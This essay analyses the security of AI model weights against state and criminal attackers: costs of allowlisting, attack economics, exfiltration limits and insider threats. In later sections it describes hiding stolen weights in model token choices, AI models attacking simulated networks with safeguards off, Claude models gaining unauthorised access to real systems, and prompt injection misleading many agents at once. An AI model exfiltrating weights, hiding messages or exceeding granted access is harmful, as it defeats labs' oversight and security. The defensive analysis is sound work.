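Conventional antivirus software blocks known malicious programs, whereas an allowlist blocks every program that nobody has approved, including new malware. But someone has to maintain the list. *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) models a large government agency that wants to introduce allowlisting. This is difficult because the agency's many machines serve different missions and need different software, which changes over time.

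This problem is worse at an AI lab, because researchers write and download new code all day. If each of 500 researchers runs into two blocked programs a week and loses 30 minutes each time, the lab loses 23,000 hours over 46 working weeks. At $200 an hour, that costs $4.6 million, or $9,200 per researcher, which is far more than EDR and its analysts cost per machine. If each request to unblock a program took ten minutes to review, the lab would need four full-time reviewers, who would soon be approving almost everything.

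Researchers would lose less time if the lab approved Python, the main programming language of AI research, once for everyone. But a simple allowlist that approves Python also lets it run any script, including an attacker's, so the list would protect them much less.

An allowlist costs much less per machine on servers that do one job. Suppose that 1,000 servers answer customers' questions with a finished model, all run the same software, and the lab updates that software once a week. If an engineer needs four hours to revise the list for each update, the yearly cost is about $42,000, or $42 per server. A second thousand identical servers would add almost nothing, because the cost depends on how varied the software is and hardly at all on the number of machines. These figures are invented, but the gap between $42 and $9,200 is so wide that better estimates would be unlikely to change which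 is cheaper.

The lab should therefore use strict allowlists on the machines that store the weights or serve the model, and rely on hardening and closely monitored EDR on researchers' laptops. Staff in finance or recruitment use a small, stable set of programs, so allowlists are practical on their laptops too.

Training servers don't fit this division neatly because they hold the weights but also run new research code every day. One compromise is to let them run only code from the lab's build system, which records who submitted it and can require a second person's approval. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's laptop could still submit malicious code in that researcher's name, and a busy reviewer might approve it. Training servers therefore need EDR and analysts as well as an allowlist. A lab should test an EDR product on its own Linux systems before buying it.

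## Why state operations get through controls that stop criminals

Logins, patches and monitored laptops stop many criminals partly because a criminal can give up and try another firm. A state that wants one developer's model weights has few other places to get them. It already has most of the tools it needs and can wait for years.

### What an attack earns and what it costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt on a firm costs a ransomware gang $10,000 and has a 20% chance of bringing in $300,000. The gang's average profit is $50,000 per attempt. If better controls cut the success rate to 2%, an attempt brings in only $6,000 on average, and the gang loses $4,000. It would probably leave long before that, because even at 16% it would make more by attacking a similar firm where the rate is still 20%.

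For a state that values the weights at $100 million, an attempt with a 2% chance of success is worth $2 million. Even if each attempt cost $1 million, the state would keep trying until the success rate fell below 1%. If it could use the gang's $10,000 methods, it would continue until the rate fell below 0.01%, whereas the gang gives up at 3.3%.

The cost of an attempt is also lower for a state than it looks from outside. Defenders often judge a system by the price of breaking it, for example $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. RAND objects that this price covers the whole development of the tool. A state that already has the exploit pays only the marginal cost of using it once more, which is roughly:

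**operators' time + chance that the attack exposes the tool × cost of replacing it**

If the operators' time costs $20,000 and the chance of exposure is 2%, using the $500,000 exploit costs $30,000 on average, or 6% of its price. Closely monitored EDR might raise the chance of exposure to 30%. The average cost would then be $170,000, still under 2% of an OC4 operation's $10 million budget.

Once defenders discover an exploit, a state may lose the use of it in every other operation that relies on it. The state therefore has reason to save its best tools for its most valuable targets, which protects ordinary firms. A frontier AI lab can't count on this protection, because it may be one of those targets.

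### A 99% defence against 500 attempts

If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A strong password, for example, resists later common guesses as well as it resists the first. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that in October 2026, Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, made more than 151,000 failed password guesses against 327 accounts in five days, or about 460 per account. If each guess had an independent 1% chance of success, about 99% of the accounts would have fallen, yet Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed.

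A 99% success rate for a defence can also be an average over very different firms. If a tenth of firms have a gap that lets through one attempt in ten, and the rest have no gap, a first attempt on a random firm succeeds 1% of the time. But 500 attempts on each firm would breach only about 10% of firms.

The model that treats attempts as independent fits a patient state better than it fits a gang repeating one trick. The firm hires people, changes suppliers and installs new software, and each change may give the attacker a new chance. An independent 2% chance of success each month gives a 62% chance of at least one success over four years. State groups work on this timescale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Government Data Stolen By Chinese Hackers* reports that Chinese state-sponsored attackers compromised at least 20 Canadian government networks and kept access over four years. The Canadian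 Centre for Cyber Security believes the attackers first spent significant time and resources learning about the networks.

Detection lowers the attacker's overall chance of success if a failed attempt can end the whole campaign. The table still assumes a 1% chance of success per attempt and a limit of 500 attempts.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance that the attacker succeeds first |
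| --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

Halving each attempt's chance of success to 0.5% would still leave the attacker with a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Against a persistent attacker, even a modest chance of detection helps much more than that improvement.

Detection seldom ends a state's interest in a target. If the 17% chance in the 5% row is for one campaign and the state can run four more, its overall chance of success rises to 60%. The defender also learns almost nothing from many of the failed attempts. A firm that sees a wrong password from an unfamiliar home internet address can block the address, but it can't tell who made the attempt.

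### Routes that baseline controls leave open

Patching and MFA help only when the attack goes through a published flaw or a login. States have several other routes.

Single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so some criminals can afford one, but states can stockpile them. Chinese law, for example, requires anyone who finds a flaw to tell the state before telling the vendor, according to RAND. With 50 zero-days rather than two, an attacker can also break the monitoring software and the second line of defence. This is one reason RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

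A simple model shows how much an attacker's stock of zero-days matters. Suppose each layer of defense is a different product picked at random from 100 common ones, each zero-day breaks one product, and the attacker has to break every layer.

| Independent layers | Attacker with 2 zero-days | Attacker with 50 zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.02% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.3% |

These figures flatter the defender. Real layers often share an operating system, and attackers collect zero-days for the most popular products first.

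In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a supplier's software update, so customers who promptly installed the update also installed the backdoor. RAND notes that the attackers also forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which let them in without a second authentication factor.

In 2026, Storm-0940 probably broke into ConnectWise, whose products include a cloud backup service. It then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments. Most attempts failed, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Backups are one of the Essential Eight, so firms that bought this service to meet that baseline also gave attackers a new route into their systems.

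An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has a valid account and key and a managed laptop, so baseline controls can't distinguish them from their colleagues until they do something unusual.

RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Someone has to get the cable into the building, which is routine for an intelligence service but hard for a gang abroad.

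AI data centres may also be vulnerable to physical attack. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, visited one with former special forces members. According to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the firm's report describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion site for six months to a year. This would be sabotage rather than theft, and outsiders can't check the claim because the public version leaves out the details. The report also mentions a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, again without details.

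### Three operations and the controls they bypassed

Patching did not stop the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, because they began before a patch existed. They compromised more than 400 organisations, including the US Energy Department, according to a trade press report reposted on SoylentNews.

The SharePoint attacks also show how states spread the cost of a tool over many victims. If the exploit cost $500,000 to develop (the true figure isn't public), that works out to $1,250 per victim. *Larmet*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, draws on the Washington Post to describe a Chinese market in which private contractors find a zero-day, break into many vulnerable organisations at once and sell the access to several government clients, which then don't have to develop an exploit themselves.

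In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. iPhones are among the more secure consumer devices, and they normally run only apps that Apple has approved, a form of allowlisting, but the spyware got in through flaws in software Apple had approved. RAND doesn't name the attacker, but an operation that can use four zero-days on one company's phones is well beyond an ordinary criminal gang.

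In the third operation, according to a British announcement in July 2025, APT 28, a group run by Russian military intelligence, used malware called AUTHENTIC ANTICS to get into Microsoft email accounts. *UK accuses Russian military intelligence of cyber espionage against West* (Krychkovska, 2025) reports that the malware occasionally displayed a genuine-looking login window and collected both the password and the access tokens. MFA does little against malware that steals tokens from the user's own machine, because the tokens let the attacker skip the login.

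### States also use cheap gaps

Russia's foreign intelligence service needed none of these methods to get into Microsoft. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), named after the company's label for the group, describes the steps:

1. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, with few attempts on each, and sent the traffic through ordinary home internet connections. This kept it below the thresholds that block accounts.
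2. One password worked, on an old test account without MFA.
3. From there, the group took over an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. It used that application to give malicious applications of its own access to staff mailboxes.

The group got in during November 2023, and Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that by then the intruders had reached a small percentage of corporate email accounts, including some that belonged to senior leaders. Microsoft says its current rules would require MFA on an account like the one the group used to get in. So the company already had the control but had not applied it to one account and one application.

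Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had also compromised at least eight American telecom carriers by December 2024. It usually gets in through flaws in routers and other network equipment, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. In July 2025, intruders linked to the group entered a European telecom company through a flaw in a Citrix gateway, but defenders spotted them before they got any further, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Neither article mentions a zero-day in these intrusions, which is weak evidence that known flaws were enough.

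AI labs have gaps of this kind too, if the Gladstone report is right. In it, a former OpenAI researcher describes two weaknesses that could let a state steal model weights. Staff had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

These cases are a good argument for baseline controls even at a lab that worries mainly about states, but they don't show that those controls would have stopped the attackers. Russia's foreign intelligence service had already forged login tokens in the SolarWinds operation, so it would probably have found another way into Microsoft even if the test account had been protected by MFA. States may also use simple methods less often than the public record suggests, because defenders are more likely to notice a guessed password than the use of an unknown flaw.

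Closing the cheap gaps mainly helps by forcing the attacker onto a route that is more expensive and more likely to expose them. With the invented figures above, the state would have to risk a $500,000 exploit, at an expected cost of $30,000 to $170,000, instead of guessing passwords almost for free. It would also have to take more steps inside the network, and each step gives an analyst another chance to notice the intrusion. **Baseline controls raise a state's costs and make its operations easier to detect, but they don't make the weights too expensive to steal.** Microsoft drew a similar lesson from its own breach, writing that the traditional way of weighing security against business risk was "simply no longer sufficient".

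### AI tools for weaker attackers

AI could give weaker attackers some of the skills that used to set states apart. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

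The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed an attack on a second network, this one targeting industrial equipment, which no model had done before.

These targets were easy because the networks had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts, and the models started with access to the network. The results show that a model can do much of the technical work an OC2 or OC3 attacker would do after breaking into a badly defended firm.

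AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger controls, including automated endpoint protection, and no deliberately planted way in. In results announced in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

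An OC1 operation has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. But several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Nobody was watching the alerts.
- AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
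- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better tools or larger budgets could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right about the models' skill, but it doesn't show that they would do as well against a firm with an alert security team. The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so the two results may differ because the tests used different targets.

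Amateurs can't buy these models without safeguards, but anyone can download and modify open-weight models, which are not far behind. AISI estimates that they trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If that lag held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the estimate may not apply to the large jumps in capability since Mythos Preview.

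States benefit from AI too. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that models performed better with larger computing budgets, and it found no plateau. A state can afford more computing than an amateur, so AI makes the lowest tiers of attacker more capable without removing the gap between them and the top tier.

### AI-assisted attacks so far

In November 2025, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to try to infiltrate about 30 targets. Anthropic said that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign, a claim that met with scepticism, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even if the figure is right, AI saved labour for a group that already had state backing, so the case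 isn't evidence that AI can lift an amateur to a higher tier.

ARTEX, a free program published in July 2026, provides more direct evidence. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Chinese and North Korean state groups use it, as do financially motivated criminals. According to Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*, the FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, and links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also reports that poorly resourced criminals now use it to carry out complex attack chains, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

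By late November 2026, the Canadian government, the British welfare department and the European Commission had all reported attacks that involved AI tools. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) quotes Canada as saying that many of the techniques and flaws are well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. Canada did not identify its attackers, so we can't tell from its case which tier of attacker benefited from AI.

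AI has so far given these attackers much more speed than stealth. By default, ARTEX does not try to hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed". In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. An amateur with these tools may therefore match an OC3 group's technical reach but make far more noise than an OC4 group would. That noise gives a staffed monitoring team a good chance of noticing the attack, although the Centre warns that future tools may be quieter.

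Noticing an attack in time is harder. Storm-0940 gained privileged access to some targets less than three hours after choosing them. In another case, an AI agent searched public code for leaked credentials and took data from a cloud store within five minutes, less time than an analyst typically needs to investigate one alert. To stop attacks that fast, security software has to block suspicious activity automatically, before anyone investigates.

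After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre mostly advised applying familiar controls faster. Its recommendations, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, include using passkeys, taking unneeded systems off the internet, and dealing with flaws "within hours, not days". A lab that could stop amateurs in 2024 by patching at a modest speed now needs to patch almost as fast as one that expects professionals.

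## Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, slower outgoing traffic

An attacker who gets past the logins, patches and alerts still has to find the weights and copy them out, which is harder than with most secrets. A good research idea may fit in a few lines of code that an engineer can remember, but the weights fill terabytes. One terabyte could hold the text of about a million books. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and because such large files are hard to move covertly.

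Hardly anyone needs to read the weights in full. Customers only need the model's answers. Most researchers need to run the model or train it further, and software can do both for them without showing them the weights. A lab can therefore keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and slow outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them while most work continues.

### What RAND asks for at each level

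| Level | Copies | Access | Outgoing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2 | Encrypted, on servers only; staff can still make extra copies there | The whole relevant development team, with hardware keys | Logs of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Restricted interfaces only | A cap for researchers who run their own code |
| SL4 | Physically separate set-ups | Special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code | A hardware cap on every connection, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |

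Even SL2 may be a step up for some labs. The speaker in *Security* said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, and guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Phishing reaches laptops first, so moving the weights off them is an obvious place to start.

At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer open the files. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

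- Researchers use only functions that the security team has reviewed. They can send inputs through the model and train it further, but they can't run their own code on the weights.
- Researchers run any code they like, on a server that releases very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
- Researchers work freely with the weights in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and nobody carries electronics in or out. This is the most flexible option, but it costs more and is hard to scale.

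Reviewing the functions takes skill because a dangerous one can look harmless. If a function returns a single weight, an insider can call it repeatedly until they have every weight. RAND warns that a function for scoring the model's errors can leak the weights in the same way if researchers can choose the scoring formula.

A restricted interface lets a developer cut off misuse, but the developer may not notice the misuse quickly, as a 2026 incident shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They could send prompts to the models but took no weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by closing the route, which it did on the day it found out. But the route had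 been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was available without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

### Fifty copies or three

If each copy of the weights has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year, the yearly chance of losing at least one is about 39% with 50 copies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 3% with three.

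Real copies share weaknesses. If one administrator's account opens all 50, deleting 49 of them doesn't stop an attacker who steals that account, because one copy is enough. Suppose half of each copy's 1% risk comes from a shared weakness and half from weaknesses specific to that copy. The total risk is then about 23% with 50 copies and 2% with three. Going from 50 copies to three removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 36, which is still a lot for such a simple measure.

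The risk also varies between copies. A copy that a researcher left on a test server two years ago is probably much easier to steal than the one in production, because nobody patches or watches the server. Copies outside the company depend on someone else's security. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One was a Meta model, which leaked in 2023 after the company began sharing it with outside researchers.

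A lab with a popular model can't limit itself to three copies of the weights, because it has to load them onto thousands of servers. But those servers run the same software behind the same defences, so they largely share the same risks. It makes more sense to count separately managed environments than individual copies. RAND's three examples are training, research and production.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

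The time an attacker needs to send the weights out over a network is:

**time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / outgoing speed in bits per second**

An attacker may not need to steal the full files. Developers usually store each weight in about 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with 4. Many large models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND notes that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Taking only a quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each, would shrink a terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes. RAND advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their stored size.

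The last two columns show the chance that this reduced copy gets out before anyone stops it, for two assumed daily chances of detection.

| Outgoing limit | Full terabyte | Reduced copy | Gets out, 1% daily detection | Gets out, 10% daily detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | About 100% | About 100% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 99% | 94% |
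| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 56% | 0.2% |

Without monitoring, every figure in the last two columns would be 100%. The strictest limit lengthens a theft from 50 seconds to 58 days, but the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed on some network devices for nearly 400 days. Without good monitoring, a limit therefore mostly delays theft.

A very long delay helps on its own, because the stolen model becomes outdated. At the upper end of AISI's estimate, open-weight models are seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap doesn't widen, a thief who needs longer than seven months gets a model no better at hacking than one anybody can download. Under RAND's SL4 example, which caps outgoing traffic at 5% of the weights' size a year, transferring the reduced copy would take 15 months.

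That cap would be very hard to combine with a popular product. For a one-terabyte model, the cap is about 13 kilobits per second, or about 400 tokens (pieces of words) of plain text per second. That is enough for eight simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each. RAND allows several protected set-ups, each with its own cap, but serving a million simultaneous users would take 125,000 set-ups, each with a copy of the weights.

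Without such a cap, a million users would generate about 1.6 gigabits of legitimate traffic per second. An attacker who disguised stolen data as 1% of that traffic could send 16 megabits per second, enough to move the reduced copy in about nine hours.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they could work without significantly limiting legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Each side seems right about a different environment. A tight limit can work on a research cluster, because researchers mostly need to take out text and charts, but not on a public service.

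For a research cluster, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. A single rogue researcher would then need more than five years to take the reduced copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need less than six weeks. RAND also suggests an overall limit of 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, 50 full quotas would add up to 60 times that limit. A lab should therefore set the overall limit first and divide it among the accounts.

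A limit on outgoing traffic also has to cover every channel through which data can be sent out. IAPS warns that thieves can use covert channels and the separate networks through which technicians manage the servers. A traffic limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the software that runs the model could hide the weights in the model's answers. At each step, the model rates the possible next tokens, and often two are about equally good. The attacker's code can choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account collects the answers and decodes them.

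At one hidden bit per token and 50 tokens per second, a single account would need over 300 years to receive the reduced copy, but a thousand accounts would need 116 days. RAND therefore recommends limiting each account's use and looking for suspicious patterns both within and across accounts. At SL4, it also suggests making small random changes to the model's outputs, which could garble a hidden message, though it considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

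Another option is to rerun some of the prompts on a trusted machine with the same weights and random numbers. If nobody has tampered with the server, its original answers should match the reruns, so frequent differences suggest tampering. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It is meant to detect an altered or replaced model, but this kind of check should also catch some hidden messages. Rounding differences between chips can change a word even when nobody has interfered, so the number of messages it catches depends on how closely reruns match when there is no tampering.

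### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls that the company introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Partners that host the models must apply equivalent controls.

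Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary, and it expects to lower them over time until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of the rest of its systems. To set the limits, the company had to work out which data normally leave its systems, and this has helped it detect intrusions. That knowledge may be as valuable as the limits themselves, because unusual traffic is hard to recognise without it.

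The 2025 standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Two-party approval should make theft by such an insider harder, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against it. In RAND's terms, the standard covers much of OC3 but little of OC4.

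By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments to test how much productivity its researchers would lose under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. If it publishes the results, they could replace much of the guesswork about lost productivity. It also aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. Outsiders still can't apply the transfer-time formula to Anthropic, because the 2025 report gives no figure for the limit on outgoing traffic and the 2026 roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

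### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's caps at SL3 are 100 people for running their own code under an output limit, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies.

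A simple model shows what the two camps may disagree about. Suppose each person with access to the weights has an independent 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or losing control of their account to a thief.

| People with access | One person is enough to steal the weights | Theft takes two compromised people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

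A lab where 100 people have access and need two-party approval is safer here than one where 20 people can each act alone. This supports the experts who saw no need to cut access to the low tens of people. But the comparison assumes that the person who approves a request pays attention. If a thief's plausible request has a 30% chance of getting through an honest colleague, the risk with 100 people is about 3%, slightly worse than with 20 people acting alone. Busy colleagues do approve requests without reading them, which also gives some support to the experts who wanted a small group.

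RAND says that restricted interfaces can ease much of this conflict between security and productivity. People who can only query the model don't need to count towards the cap on people who can copy the weights. It is probably best to move most people to restricted interfaces first, then require two-party approval for the rest, and only then decide whether the rest should number 20 or 100. Screening the people who keep access is a separate measure.

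### When most of the users are AI agents

RAND's caps limit how many people can access the weights, with at most 100 in the largest group. In 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 AI agents running at once. Most presumably have no access to the weights, but an agent that runs experiments for an authorised researcher may need the same credentials as the researcher. A cap of 100 people would then no longer limit how many programs can reach the weights.

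If a lab gave each of 30,000 agents RAND's one-gigabyte monthly quota, together they could take out 30 terabytes a month, enough for 30 full copies of a one-terabyte model. Agents should therefore share the quota of the person they work for.

The risks from AI agents also aren't independent, because agents that run on the same model have the same weaknesses. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could mislead thousands of them at once. For the same reason, two agents built on one model shouldn't count as two parties when one approves the other's request. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems a reasonable way to save time, but a person should still approve any request that would give access to the weights.

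Agents can also cross a misconfigured boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an error in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The incidents didn't involve theft of weights, but they are a good reason to build limits into hardware, where a mistake in a settings file can't switch them off.

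Monitoring of agents also has gaps. rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. It would be more useful to measure how much data each person and all their agents can take out together than to count the people with access.

### What it costs and whom it stops

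No good public figures exist for these costs. The estimates below are for a lab with 300 researchers who now work directly with the weights. They assume that everyone's time costs $200 an hour, that each person works 1,840 hours a year, and that a theft would cause a $100 million loss.

| Control | Assumption | Cost per year | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and deleting copies | 1 engineer | $370,000 | 0.4 points |
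| Two-party approval | 20 requests a day, half an hour of staff time each | $460,000 | 0.5 points |
| Output limits | 3 engineers | $1.1 million | 1.1 points |
| Restricted interfaces | 5 engineers, and each researcher loses 2 hours a week | $7.4 million | 7.4 points |

Three quarters of the cost of restricted interfaces is researchers' lost time, so the total depends on how many of them have to use the slower tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, which none of the ordinary SL3 interfaces allows. If only 50 of the 300 researchers do such work and the others lose no time, the total cost falls to about $2.8 million.

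Deleting copies of the weights is the best value against every tier, because it costs little and almost nobody needs the deleted copies. Amateurs and individual professionals (OC1 and OC2) will rarely reach a well-guarded production system, but they may well find a forgotten server that still holds a copy. Also slowing outgoing traffic adds little protection against them.

Restricted interfaces, two-party approval and quotas help most against OC3. Controls at the edge of the network are almost useless against a resentful researcher who already has a valid login, but these three keep the researcher from copying the weights. A criminal gang that steals the researcher's login faces the same obstacle. Each control also closes an easy route for a state, which could otherwise steal the weights with just one such login.

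OC4 attackers may take over the program that enforces an output limit, or the administrator account that can change it, and they can wait 58 days. A hardware limit is much harder to remove remotely, so RAND requires one starting at SL4. It slows the transfer even if the attacker controls every server behind it, which gives a good monitoring team weeks to notice. An OC5 operation is more likely to have someone inside the data centre, or to have tampered with equipment before delivery, in which case the network speed hardly matters.

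## Vetting, monitoring and other insider-threat measures

Restricting access to the weights limits what any one employee can steal, but the lab still won't know whether the people who keep access are trustworthy. Employees become threats in different ways, so a measure that works against one kind of insider can be useless against another.

### Four kinds of insider

- **The careless** leak without meaning to, for example by discussing their work at a conference.
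- **The disgruntled** act on their own account, out of anger or conviction. Employees who steal to start a company of their own fit here too, even if they bear no grudge.
- **The recruited** joined honestly, but an outsider later bribed, persuaded, seduced or threatened them.
- **The planted** were working for someone else before they applied.

The second column draws on RAND's 2024 scores and on the later study of research ideas by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

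| Insider | Weakest attacker likely to benefit | Measures that fit | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | OC1 | Training, automatic blocks on risky uploads | A friendly question over dinner |
| Disgruntled | OC3 | Logging, two-person rules, exit procedures | Whatever the employee remembers |
| Recruited | OC3 for bribes, OC4 for long operations | Reporting of approaches, travel rules, two-person rules, compartments | Slow theft that looks like normal work |
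| Planted | OC4, more often OC5 | Deep background checks, compartments | An agent with a clean past and real skills |

Carelessness is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because careless people don't hide what they do. About 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain an unprotected password or key, according to the earlier RAND report, as cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Software can reject such a change before it leaves the laptop, but it can't stop a researcher from telling a stranger too much. The experts in RAND's study considered human approaches of this kind the highest-priority threat.

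Coercion often starts with a request for a favour that seems harmless. The adversary then reveals that the favour broke a rule or a law and threatens to report the employee. That threat works only while the employee fears the employer's reaction. A lab can weaken it by promising not to punish people who report an approach early, even if they have already made a mistake. From the second level up, RAND's scheme includes a protected channel for reporting security concerns. At the fourth level, it requires staff with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure.

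Compulsory holidays are another measure at the fourth level. Someone else does the absent person's job for two weeks and may notice an odd export or an account that nobody can explain. Most staff take holidays anyway, so the measure costs little beyond training the stand-in.

### Why screening everyone works badly

Suppose a lab with 2,000 staff has two hostile insiders. It gives everyone a test that catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The test would flag about 200 innocent employees and one or two hostile ones, so a flagged person has about a 1 in 126 chance of being hostile. There is also a 36% chance that at least one of the two insiders passes.

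The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for 10,000 government employees, including ten spies.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent staff who fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
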